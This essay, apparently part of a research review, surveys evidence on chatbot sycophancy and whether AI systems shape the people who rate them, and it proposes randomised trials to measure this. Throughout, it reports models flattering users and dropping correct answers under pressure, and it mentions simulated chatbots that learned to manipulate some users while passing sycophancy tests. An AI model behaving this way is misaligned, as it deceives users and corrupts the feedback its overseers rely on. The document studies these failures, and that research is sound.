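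Chatbots can influence people during ordinary tasks without aiming to. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied the summaries that chatbots write when asked about historical events, in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports that these summaries can shift people's social and political opinions even when nobody intends them to. But a biased summary may shift opinions without earning a better rating, in which case the shaping is incidental.

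People may also resist unintended influence less. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test in which learning of a chatbot's intent to persuade cut the average shift in people's attitudes from about 13 points to 6.3. A company can disclose that it instructed its chatbot to persuade, but it can't easily warn users about an influence it doesn't know the chatbot has.

Even a reliable measure of persuasion wouldn't show how much evaluators' feedback changes, because most of these experiments measure opinions, whereas feedback consists of actions such as clicking, rating and returning. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Across eight strategies, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.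 A model that gets better at winning arguments may therefore get no better at making people return to it.

However, ordinary training could plausibly make models more persuasive by accident. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short, slow replies in the 2026 study, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their enjoyment fell by about 6. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If developers reward replies that users find informative, they may select for replies packed with claims, which are also more persuasive.

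This shaping would be incidental, but it could still grow as developers optimise harder for approval. The experiment doesn't establish that this happens, since people may have rated the slower AI lower partly because they disliked waiting a minute and a half for each reply.

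## Are newer and larger models more sycophantic?

Persuasion experiments show what chatbots can do when researchers tell them to argue for something. Sycophancy appears without that instruction, and researchers have measured it in older and newer models of many sizes. If training on people's approval produces sycophancy, and stronger training produces more of it, newer and larger models should be more sycophantic.

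In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to agree with opinions users had stated, and a 2023 study of Google's PaLM models also found that sycophancy grew with size. But training for human approval can't fully explain this. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that Perez and colleagues saw the behaviour in models that had only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback neither added to it nor removed it. However, another researcher reran one of the tests on OpenAI's text-prediction models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

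### Newer models

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Each of the 30 decisions had two messages, one for each leaning. A language model then counted the points for and against the user's leaning in each first reply.

Every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version the researchers told to make people feel confident.

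This comparison covers many models but only the start of a conversation, before the user can object. About a quarter of the replies contained no points on either side. The researchers scored these as balanced, which pulls the averages towards the middle and could hide part of a trend.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, some containing false claims and others demanding praise. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored the replies from 1 (neutral or a refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement). Keough ran each prompt without extra instructions and with two kinds of instruction to resist false claims. The praise scores in the table come from the runs without extra instructions.

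| Generation | All replies | No extra instructions | Praise, strongest version | Praise, smallest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2.77 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 3.19 | 2.64 |

Sycophancy rose in Gemini 2.5 and fell back in Gemini 3.0, so comparing any two neighbouring generations would have shown a misleading trend. When users demanded praise, the strongest version tested in every generation flattered them more than the smallest one did. That is consistent with capability making flattery worse, but each praise score is based on only about 50 prompts. The judge was also one of the models tested, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores were Keough and people close to him.

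Anthropic reports a clear drop in sycophancy between two versions of Claude. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users pushed back more often when discussing relationships, and sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without it.

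Anthropic then wrote practice conversations that imitated the ways users push back. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour. To test the result, the researchers gave newer models real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and the newer models continued them as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and the rate fell on other subjects too.

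Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the practice conversations caused the improvement. The choice of test conversations may also have exaggerated the improvement. If some of them came from Opus 4.6, they were chosen because that model had failed, which would favour its successor.

### More flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied their classification of potentially harmful influence to another set of Anthropic data, conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, moral judgments or actions rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

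The share of flagged conversations began rising soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise was gradual, continuing over several months, whereas a change caused only by the new models should have been more abrupt. Conversations also moved towards riskier subjects such as relationships, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the share increased within those subjects too.

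The researchers also saw more signs of vulnerability among users. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or different people may have started rating conversations.

Better models could even raise the share of rated conversations that are worrying, by giving users less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 (3%) are worrying and 400 are complaints about broken code. If a new model cuts the complaints to 100, users rate only 700 conversations, and the same 30 make up 4.3% of them. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations and don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

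Their measure also covers more than sycophancy. If Claude writes a user's break-up message without flattering anyone, the conversation may still count as one that could distort the user's actions.

### Larger models

On questions with a correct answer, larger models are usually less sycophantic. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding an answer that a student might suggest. A correct suggestion raised the accuracy of GPT‑4.1-nano, the smallest model, by about 15 percentage points, and an incorrect one lowered it by about as much. The total swing was 30 points, compared with 8 for GPT‑4o.

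But GPT‑4.1, a newer and generally more capable model than GPT‑4o, was more sycophantic. It switched to an answer the user had mentioned on 6.2% of questions, compared with 4.4% for GPT‑4o. Among OpenAI's models, then, larger size went with less sycophancy, but a later release date went with more.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez et al., 2026) tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Size was the main influence on whether a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. Training to follow instructions could make small models easier to sway but usually made large ones harder.

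A third result is often grouped under sycophancy, but it is closer to careless marking than to flattery because no user had expressed an opinion. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested six small models on scoring how well pictures matched written descriptions. The smallest gave high scores without citing enough visual evidence in 22.3% of cases, compared with 6.0% for a model about 15 times as large.

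Larger models may do better on factual tests because they know more, even if they are no less inclined to please. A model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for rejecting the user's suggestion. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates this uninformed deference from true sycophancy, in which a model gives in even though it is competent to answer. A version of the language model Qwen showed true sycophancy mostly in English, its strongest language.

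More knowledge should make a model less likely to defer to users out of ignorance, but it doesn't stop the model from deferring to win their approval. Knowledge also helps less when someone demands praise or describes one side of a quarrel, because there may be no correct answer to know.

### Where sycophancy arises

Yao and colleagues tested 13 saved copies of open models from different stages of training to see when sycophancy develops. The earliest were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The others were trained further on examples of good replies, and some also on preferences between replies.

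The researchers distinguished how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a suggestion moves it. They measured firmness as the model's lead:

lead = ln(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's suggestion 20%. Its answer's lead, measured as the log of the ratio, is ln(3), or about 1.1. After later training, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, so the lead is about 4.6. If the user's push reduces both leads by 2, only the base model changes its answer.

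Later training increased the models' typical leads by a factor of about 2 to 20, while accuracy usually changed much less. A model that changes its answer less often may therefore give the user's opinion just as much weight as before, and it is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Models presumably learn this from human writing, in which an expert's claim usually counts as evidence.

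When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the released chatbots dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In one family of models, giving in was most common after training on example replies, and training on preferences then reduced it. In another, it increased with every stage of training.

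Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved copies of 30 models in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* and reached a partly different conclusion. They gave each model a moral question, wrote its first verdict for it, and then had the user disagree. They compared the result with what happened when the user made a neutral remark instead, because models sometimes change their verdict without any pressure.

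Most of these models already showed deference and gave in to objections before later training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after its developers added instruction-style text to its initial training. Later training changed the effect by a median of 11 points across models, sometimes up and sometimes down.

The two studies may disagree because Yao and colleagues tested whether models gave up their own answers, while Huang and Cai supplied an answer that the model might never have chosen. Developers have also made the training stages less distinct by including instructions in initial training. Both studies show that some sycophancy can arise before anyone rewards a model for pleasing people.

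Later training also strongly affects which questions a model gives way on. In one scenario, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed, the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own chatbot, built from the same base model, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. Two models with similar average scores can therefore fail on quite different questions.

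### What training and user profiles add

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for sources of sycophancy in both training and use (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They started with three collections of human preferences between chatbot replies. In all three, people preferred the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

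Much of this preference was reasonable, because people often liked agreement when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on replies, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to represent diverse values. So whether human feedback rewards inappropriate agreement depends on which people developers ask and what those people are asked to judge.

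AI judges can create similar pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, the judge was instructed to reward replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with instructions that promoted it and another with instructions that promoted its opposite.

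After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. This is direct evidence that stronger optimisation of a flawed target can increase sycophancy. However, the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. The optimisation pressure came from an AI judge, so it would not depend on changes in human evaluators.

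Giving the model information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before their message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. All 14 became more sycophantic, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT‑4o mini). A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone can't explain the increase.

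The profiles were synthetic, and a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect. Still, a test without profiles or memory may underestimate how sycophantic a chatbot is when it has information about the user. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed open to it.

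### Have developers fixed it, or do the tests miss it?

One encouraging explanation for a flat or falling trend is that developers can train sycophancy away as models improve. The results from Claude and experiments on open models support this. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin (2026) trained five models on pairs of prompts with and without social pressure, using separate rewards for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence. Sycophancy fell on every measure. It also fell by up to 17 points on a public test that used a kind of pressure not included in the training.

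Sometimes an instruction is enough to reduce sycophancy. When Keough told the Gemini models to challenge false claims, their average score fell from 2.21 to 1.16. For demands for praise, it fell from 3.27 to 1.28. Developers who notice a problem this responsive to instructions and training have a good chance of reducing it.

The other explanation is that tests detect only obvious sycophancy. In Keough's data, about 94% of mildly or moderately sycophantic replies passed a test based on whether the model refused the request. One model called a user a visionary for inventing a colour named "Blellow". The reply received the worst possible score for sycophancy but passed because there was nothing harmful to refuse.

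Tests can also use the wrong kind of pressure. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), five models that handle images and text gave way to a plain statement 58% of the time and to an appeal to authority 45% of the time. Expressing strong conviction had the least effect on most of them. A developer who trained a model only to withstand forceful users could miss its main weakness. A more worrying example is the simulated chatbots that learned to manipulate only some users and passed standard sycophancy tests.

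Longer exchanges give models more chances to be sycophantic. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine and then contradicted each answer. Accuracy fell for every model, by 6.3 percentage points on average. Models that reason before answering shifted towards calling reviews genuine about as much as the others did.

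Jittham also argues that more capable models drift further, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI's o3 abandoned correct answers in 18% of trials, compared with 13% for GPT‑4.1. But GPT‑4.1 had initially called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, so it had little room to drift further that way. The paper also says o3's accuracy fell by 7 points, while the changes it reports in o3's answers imply a fall of 11.5.

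A low sycophancy score can reflect a fault. *SWAY* (2026) reports that an instruction to avoid sycophancy made two Claude models more likely to disagree with users. A useless model that ignored everything users said would score well on the same test.

Training clearly reduces the forms of sycophancy that developers target, and some of the improvement carries over to other forms. The encouraging explanation is therefore plausible for ordinary flattery, but it is less convincing for flattery that depends on a user's profile or history, because few of these tests include that information.

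Comparing a company's progress on the sycophancy tests it already uses with its progress on tests it has never seen would help separate the explanations. Suppose the company's published sycophancy rate falls from 20% to 10% between two models, and independent researchers then run both models on new tests. If the rate halves there too, training has probably reduced sycophancy in general. If it doesn't change, the company has mostly fixed the cases it was measuring.

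The new tests would need long conversations, realistic user profiles and both subtle and obvious flattery. They would also need some users whose objections are right and some whose objections are wrong, so that a model that never changed its answers couldn't pass. The same judges should score both models, preferably with people checking the moderate cases, because the AI judges in Keough's study disagreed most about those. For questions with fixed answers, researchers could compare how much user pressure shifts answers that both models initially give with equal confidence.

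### Pressure on the chatbot and change in the user

Even a perfect sycophancy test would measure a chatbot's replies, whereas evaluator-shaping is a change in a person. Sycophancy and evaluator-shaping are related because evaluators who reward agreement put pressure on a chatbot to agree. If a model becomes more sycophantic when trained on user ratings, that is a sign of this pressure.

Sycophancy is an imperfect sign of the influence of user ratings, because base models can defer to users before anyone has rated their answers, and AI judges can also reward agreement. Comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with user ratings and one without, would show how much sycophancy the ratings add.

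That still wouldn't show whether the users had changed, because they may always have liked flattery. Influence can also grow while sycophancy falls. In the experiment with 30 decisions, the more sycophantic chatbot shifted people's choices less than the ordinary one did.

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing people after they get guidance from Claude. Interviews could show what people did with the advice, but measuring whether their beliefs or standards changed would also require knowing what those were before the conversation.

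## Which observations would show whether the problem grows with capability?

A randomised trial can show whether using a chatbot changes how people judge its replies, by comparing its users with similar people who used something else. Chat transcripts can't show this because they don't include how the same users would have judged the replies if they had never used the chatbot. To find out whether shaping grows with capability, the trial would also have to compare a weaker system with a stronger one.

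### Rising, flat or falling

The positions in the dispute predict different things about evaluator-shaping per hour of use:

| Prediction | Reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It rises with capability | Stronger systems find more ways to raise their scores by changing people | A stronger system trained on the same feedback changes people no more than a weaker one |
| It stays flat | People resist influence, or soon get as much flattery as they want | A clear difference between the systems in either direction |
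| It falls as developers correct it | Companies notice the problem and train it away | Newer released models change people more than older ones |

People may spend more time with a more capable chatbot. If they use it for twice as long, it could shape them twice as much in total at the same hourly rate. Researchers can measure the rate by giving everyone the same number of sessions, and the total by letting people use the system as much as they like.

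If newer models shape people less, developers may have corrected the problem, or the models may serve people's existing tastes so well that changing those tastes would bring little benefit. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare released models with each other, and also compare a weak system with a strong one trained on the same feedback. If shaping falls among released models but rises when the feedback is the same, developers are holding back a tendency that grows with capability. If it falls in both comparisons, capability itself probably reduces shaping.

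To show that shaping stays the same as capability grows, a trial must have a margin of error narrow enough to rule out any change large enough to matter. Finding no significant difference in a small trial isn't enough.

Researchers should also publish their predictions in advance, because results like these are easy to explain afterwards. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, only 2.4% predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would move people away from their initial leanings and that extra sycophancy would push the other way.

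### Raters change even when the models don't

Ratings can drift while the system stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors to the site compare replies from two unnamed models, then pick one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The analysis used only votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

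For the same pair of models, the share of votes marking both as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But visitors' choices between the models hardly changed. Throughout 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner.

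Individual voters, whom the site identifies by network address, also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month, so an influx of fussier visitors can't fully explain the drift. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first vote, so they had probably raised their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using better chatbots.

This is good evidence that evaluators change, and the timing fits the idea that better AI makes people more demanding. But nobody randomly assigned the voters to better or worse AI. Voters also wrote their own prompts, which may have become harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even if AI did cause the change, it was not rewarded shaping, because stricter standards lower a system's scores.

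A developer who counts thumbs-ups would see this drift as a decline in quality, while one who asks people to choose between two replies would hardly notice it. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using other pairs of unchanged models as a reference. For frequently judged models, this cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Individual ratings are also noisy. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, along with ideas written by AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose by 0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), which could be chance. One person's rating had to move by more than about 4.4 points for the team to be confident that the person's view had changed.

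Between the two rounds, the team used the first round's ratings to choose better AI ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in people's ratings of the human-written idea. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days and chose the same reply as before only 68% of the time.

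These studies had no comparison group of people who hadn't used AI, so they can't show that AI caused any of the changes. Comparing raters with one another doesn't solve this, because their standards may drift together. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which tracked reviewers scoring an AI agent, had to assume that no such shared drift had occurred.

Existing training data doesn't help much either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the available datasets usually don't record what raters had seen before, and don't always identify the rater. Developers could fix this cheaply by recording both.

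### A month with a chatbot

Most research on AI-assisted decisions still takes place in single sessions, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). A few recent trials have lasted for weeks. One of the largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had 2,028 UK adults talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each person to a version, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory.

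In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed. Yet people who had used the warmer versions ended the month 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (3.2 to 8.5).

Whether such a change is rewarded therefore depends on what a company measures. A month of use reduced warmth's advantage in people's ratings but may have increased its advantage in return visits. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure return visits after the trial, so the increase is a guess based on what people said they wanted.

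Participants were most interested in future companionship after using a moderately warm version of the test model. The team also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the test model's normal behaviour to the moderately warm version. This trend could increase shaping, but it reflects how companies train their models, which may have little to do with capability.

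Memory made little difference to most results, although people clearly noticed it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, where repeated use changed people's views of the chatbot more than personalisation did. But neither team had trained its chatbot to use personal information to win approval, so we can't tell from these results what such a chatbot could do.

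In the 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues measured whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned to discuss personal topics, and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to talk about anything. It barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics, going from 20.2% to 19.0%.

None of these trials compared a weaker system with a stronger one, or asked users and non-users to rate the same replies. They were also short. An earlier study of Replika, a companion chatbot, lasted 12 weeks but followed only 28 users, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

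### A test with fixed outputs

A better experiment would use saved replies, so that everyone judges exactly the same thing. To test the effect of stronger optimisation, it could work like this:

1. Developers train two copies of one language model on the same human ratings, one lightly and one heavily.
2. Researchers save replies from both copies and from an unrelated model, including some replies with known mistakes.
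3. Volunteers rate a sample of the saved replies without knowing which model wrote them.
4. The researchers randomly assign each volunteer to the lightly trained copy, the heavily trained copy or no chatbot for several months.
5. All the volunteers rate another sample of the saved replies, again without knowing the source.
6. The researchers repeat the ratings a few months after the volunteers stop using the chatbots, to see whether any change lasts.

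If users and non-users rate the same replies differently by more than chance can explain, using the chatbot changed how people judge, which is evaluator-shaping. This shaping is rewarded if it favours the chatbot.

Suppose users of the heavily trained copy give its saved replies an average of 7.4 out of 10 and the unrelated model's replies 6.6. Non-users give them 7.0 and 6.8. If the developer scores the system by its average rating, the shaping is worth 7.4 − 7.0 = 0.4 points. If the score depends on how the system compares with the other model, the calculation is:

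(7.4 − 6.6) − (7.0 − 6.8) = 0.6 points

If users had instead rated every reply half a point higher than non-users did, the shaping would raise the average rating without changing how the replies compare with each other. The researchers would repeat the calculation for the lightly trained copy. If the heavily trained copy gained more, that would support the prediction that shaping rises with capability.

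Users might also prefer a familiar chatbot because they have learned how to read its answers. The replies with known mistakes help check this. If users rate the system higher but catch its mistakes as often as non-users do, the change may be harmless. If they also miss more mistakes, their feedback has become less reliable.

### Varying the horizon, memory and setting

Even a clear result wouldn't prove that training had selected for the change, since heavy training might produce a style that people happen to like more over time. To test for selection, developers could train one copy of the system on people's immediate ratings and another on the ratings the same people give over the following month. Only the second copy could be rewarded for changing people in ways that raise their later ratings. If it changed people in those ways more than the first copy did, training had probably selected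 for the change.

The developers would have to choose a version of each copy in advance. If they tried several and kept whichever did best over a month, they would give the short-horizon copy a long horizon too. An outer loop had this effect in simulations by Krueger and colleagues.

Another version of the experiment would give half of each group a chatbot with memory. Unlike in the existing trials, the developers would train the chatbot to raise its ratings while it had access to its memory. The saved replies would also need to suit any user, because a reply written around one person's life would make little sense to another.

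Researchers can study people who have used a system for years by taking it away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 at a follow-up two weeks later. By then, the two-week group also reported using AI less, but their ChatGPT records showed no significant difference. Trials should therefore record what people do as well as what they report.

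Adding the saved replies to such a trial would show whether people's standards shift back when they stop using AI. But a withdrawal trial can miss the most lasting changes, because those won't reverse when people stop. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

Some effects of chatbots continue after people lose access to them. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Differences in how doctors practised disappeared as soon as the experiment ended, but the patients kept having more diagnostic tests in the following months.

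Finally, researchers could randomise whole communities, such as schools or workplaces, giving the system to everyone in some, half the members of others and nobody in the rest. If a system changes people partly through their friends, a trial that gives it to scattered individuals will miss some of the effect. Comparing non-users in the half-covered communities with people in the communities without it would show how much influence spreads from person to person.

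### How many people would it take?

To compare two groups of equal size, researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| Aim | Groups | People per group |
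|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.20 | 2 | About 390 |
| Detect an effect of 0.05 | 2 | About 6,300 |
| Tell an effect of 0.10 from one of 0.05, with a control group for each system | 4 | About 12,500 |

The four-group design is for systems that researchers test separately, such as one model this year and its successor next year. Each system needs its own control group because people and their standards may change in between. All four groups add random error, which doubles the number of people needed in each. Testing both systems at once requires fewer people because researchers can compare the two sets of users directly, with about 6,300 people in each.

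Showing that shaping does not change with capability takes somewhat more people. If two systems have the same effect, researchers need about 8,400 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.05 or more in either direction.

Adjusting for ratings that each person gave before the trial reduces the required sample sizes. If those ratings correlate at 0.6 with the person's later ones, roughly the consistency that Zhang and colleagues found, the four-group design needs about 8,000 people per group instead of 12,500.

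Participant losses and low use push the required sample size back up. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but could analyse only 981. At that rate of loss, a trial that needed 50,000 people at the end would have to enrol about 129,000. Low use increases the required sample even more. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot in *Directional AI Advice* used it. At that rate, an effect of 0.20 on users would shrink to 0.034 across the whole group, and detecting it would take about 13,600 people per group instead of 390.

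Randomising communities also requires more people, because members of a community tend to resemble one another. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people measured in each community and ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between communities. With 50 people per community and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial needs almost twice as many people.

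An average can hide a large effect on a few people, such as the 2% of simulated users whom one chatbot learned to treat differently. If a system shifted 2% of real users by a full standard deviation, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it. Researchers would do better to identify people who may be susceptible before the trial and analyse them separately.

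### What existing studies leave out

| Kind of study | Random assignment of people | Longest use | Capability varied with the same feedback target | Users and non-users rate the same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on simulated users | No real people | None | Yes, for planning horizon | No |
| Experiments on social media feeds | Yes | Six months | No | No |
| Google's search-ad studies | Yes | Typically about three months | No | Partly: both groups end on the same version |
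| Persuasion experiments | Yes | Minutes | No: capability varied, but without training on users' feedback | No |
| Multi-week chatbot trials | Yes | Four weeks | No | No |
| Chatbot Arena votes | No | Fifteen months | No | Partly: same models, but new replies and no unexposed group |
| Repeated ratings of one idea | No | Weeks | No | Partly: same idea, but no unexposed group |

Researchers have used most of the necessary methods, but in separate studies. Varying capability while keeping the feedback target the same is the hardest part to add, because it requires control over how a system is trained.

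### Who could run the experiment?

A company with hundreds of millions of users already has enough to assign 12,500 to each version and keep the groups separate for months. Hohnhold and colleagues say that much of their method for measuring lasting changes in search users would also work outside advertising, for example to study how often people visit a website. The company would need to keep an older model running and ask people to rate saved outputs. Because the company might not want to publish an unwelcome result, outside researchers should register the plan and have the right to publish.

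AI laboratories are best placed to train two copies of a leading model that differ only in how hard they were optimised. Some already take part in broadly similar trials. OpenAI worked with Shi and colleagues, and Google DeepMind ran the five-day trial of personalised advice.

Public bodies can run a smaller version without a company's help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, worked on the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots. That trial used Llama, a model anyone can download, and 89% of participants completed it. Researchers could train light and heavy copies of an open model in the same way, though the results might not hold for the most capable closed models.

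Cost would limit the size of an independent trial. Suppose participants use a chatbot for ten minutes every weekday for 12 weeks, a total of ten hours. At $20 an hour, the rate Akbulut and colleagues paid, paying 780 participants would cost about $156,000, and paying 50,000 would cost $10 million, not counting staff and computing.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows researchers approved by a national regulator to request internal data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. An approved team could, for example, request the results of past A/B tests and look for lasting changes in users after a platform introduced a stronger ranking model.

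But Article 40 gives access to data that a company already has. It doesn't require the company to randomise users, preserve an old model or collect new ratings. It also covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a service the Commission has designated.

### Consent and harm

People who join such a trial should know that it may change them, but telling them exactly what the researchers expect could change the result. A reasonable compromise is to tell them beforehand that the chatbots differ, that using one may affect their opinions and habits, and that they can leave at any time. The researchers can explain the rest afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues gave this explanation even to people who dropped out, told them which version they had used and let them ask for their data to be deleted.

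A small pilot can catch some problems early. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the same team noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, and changed the chatbot's instructions before the main trial.

Large trials can harm many people even when the risk to each one is small. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. In a group of 12,500, that would be about 540 people. Researchers would need to monitor participants, offer support and set rules for stopping early, even though this pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

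Excluding vulnerable people would make the trial safer, but it might remove those the system affects most. A withdrawal trial is probably better for them because it reduces exposure to a product they already use, though it still needs care because some may rely on the chatbot for support. For everyone else, researchers could limit the trial to systems no more influential than those already on the market.

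Trials in whole communities may also affect people who never agreed to take part, since someone who declines to use a chatbot can't easily avoid friends whose views it has changed. Researchers would need the community's agreement as well as each user's consent, and should begin with low-risk subjects such as hobbies before testing politics or personal relationships.
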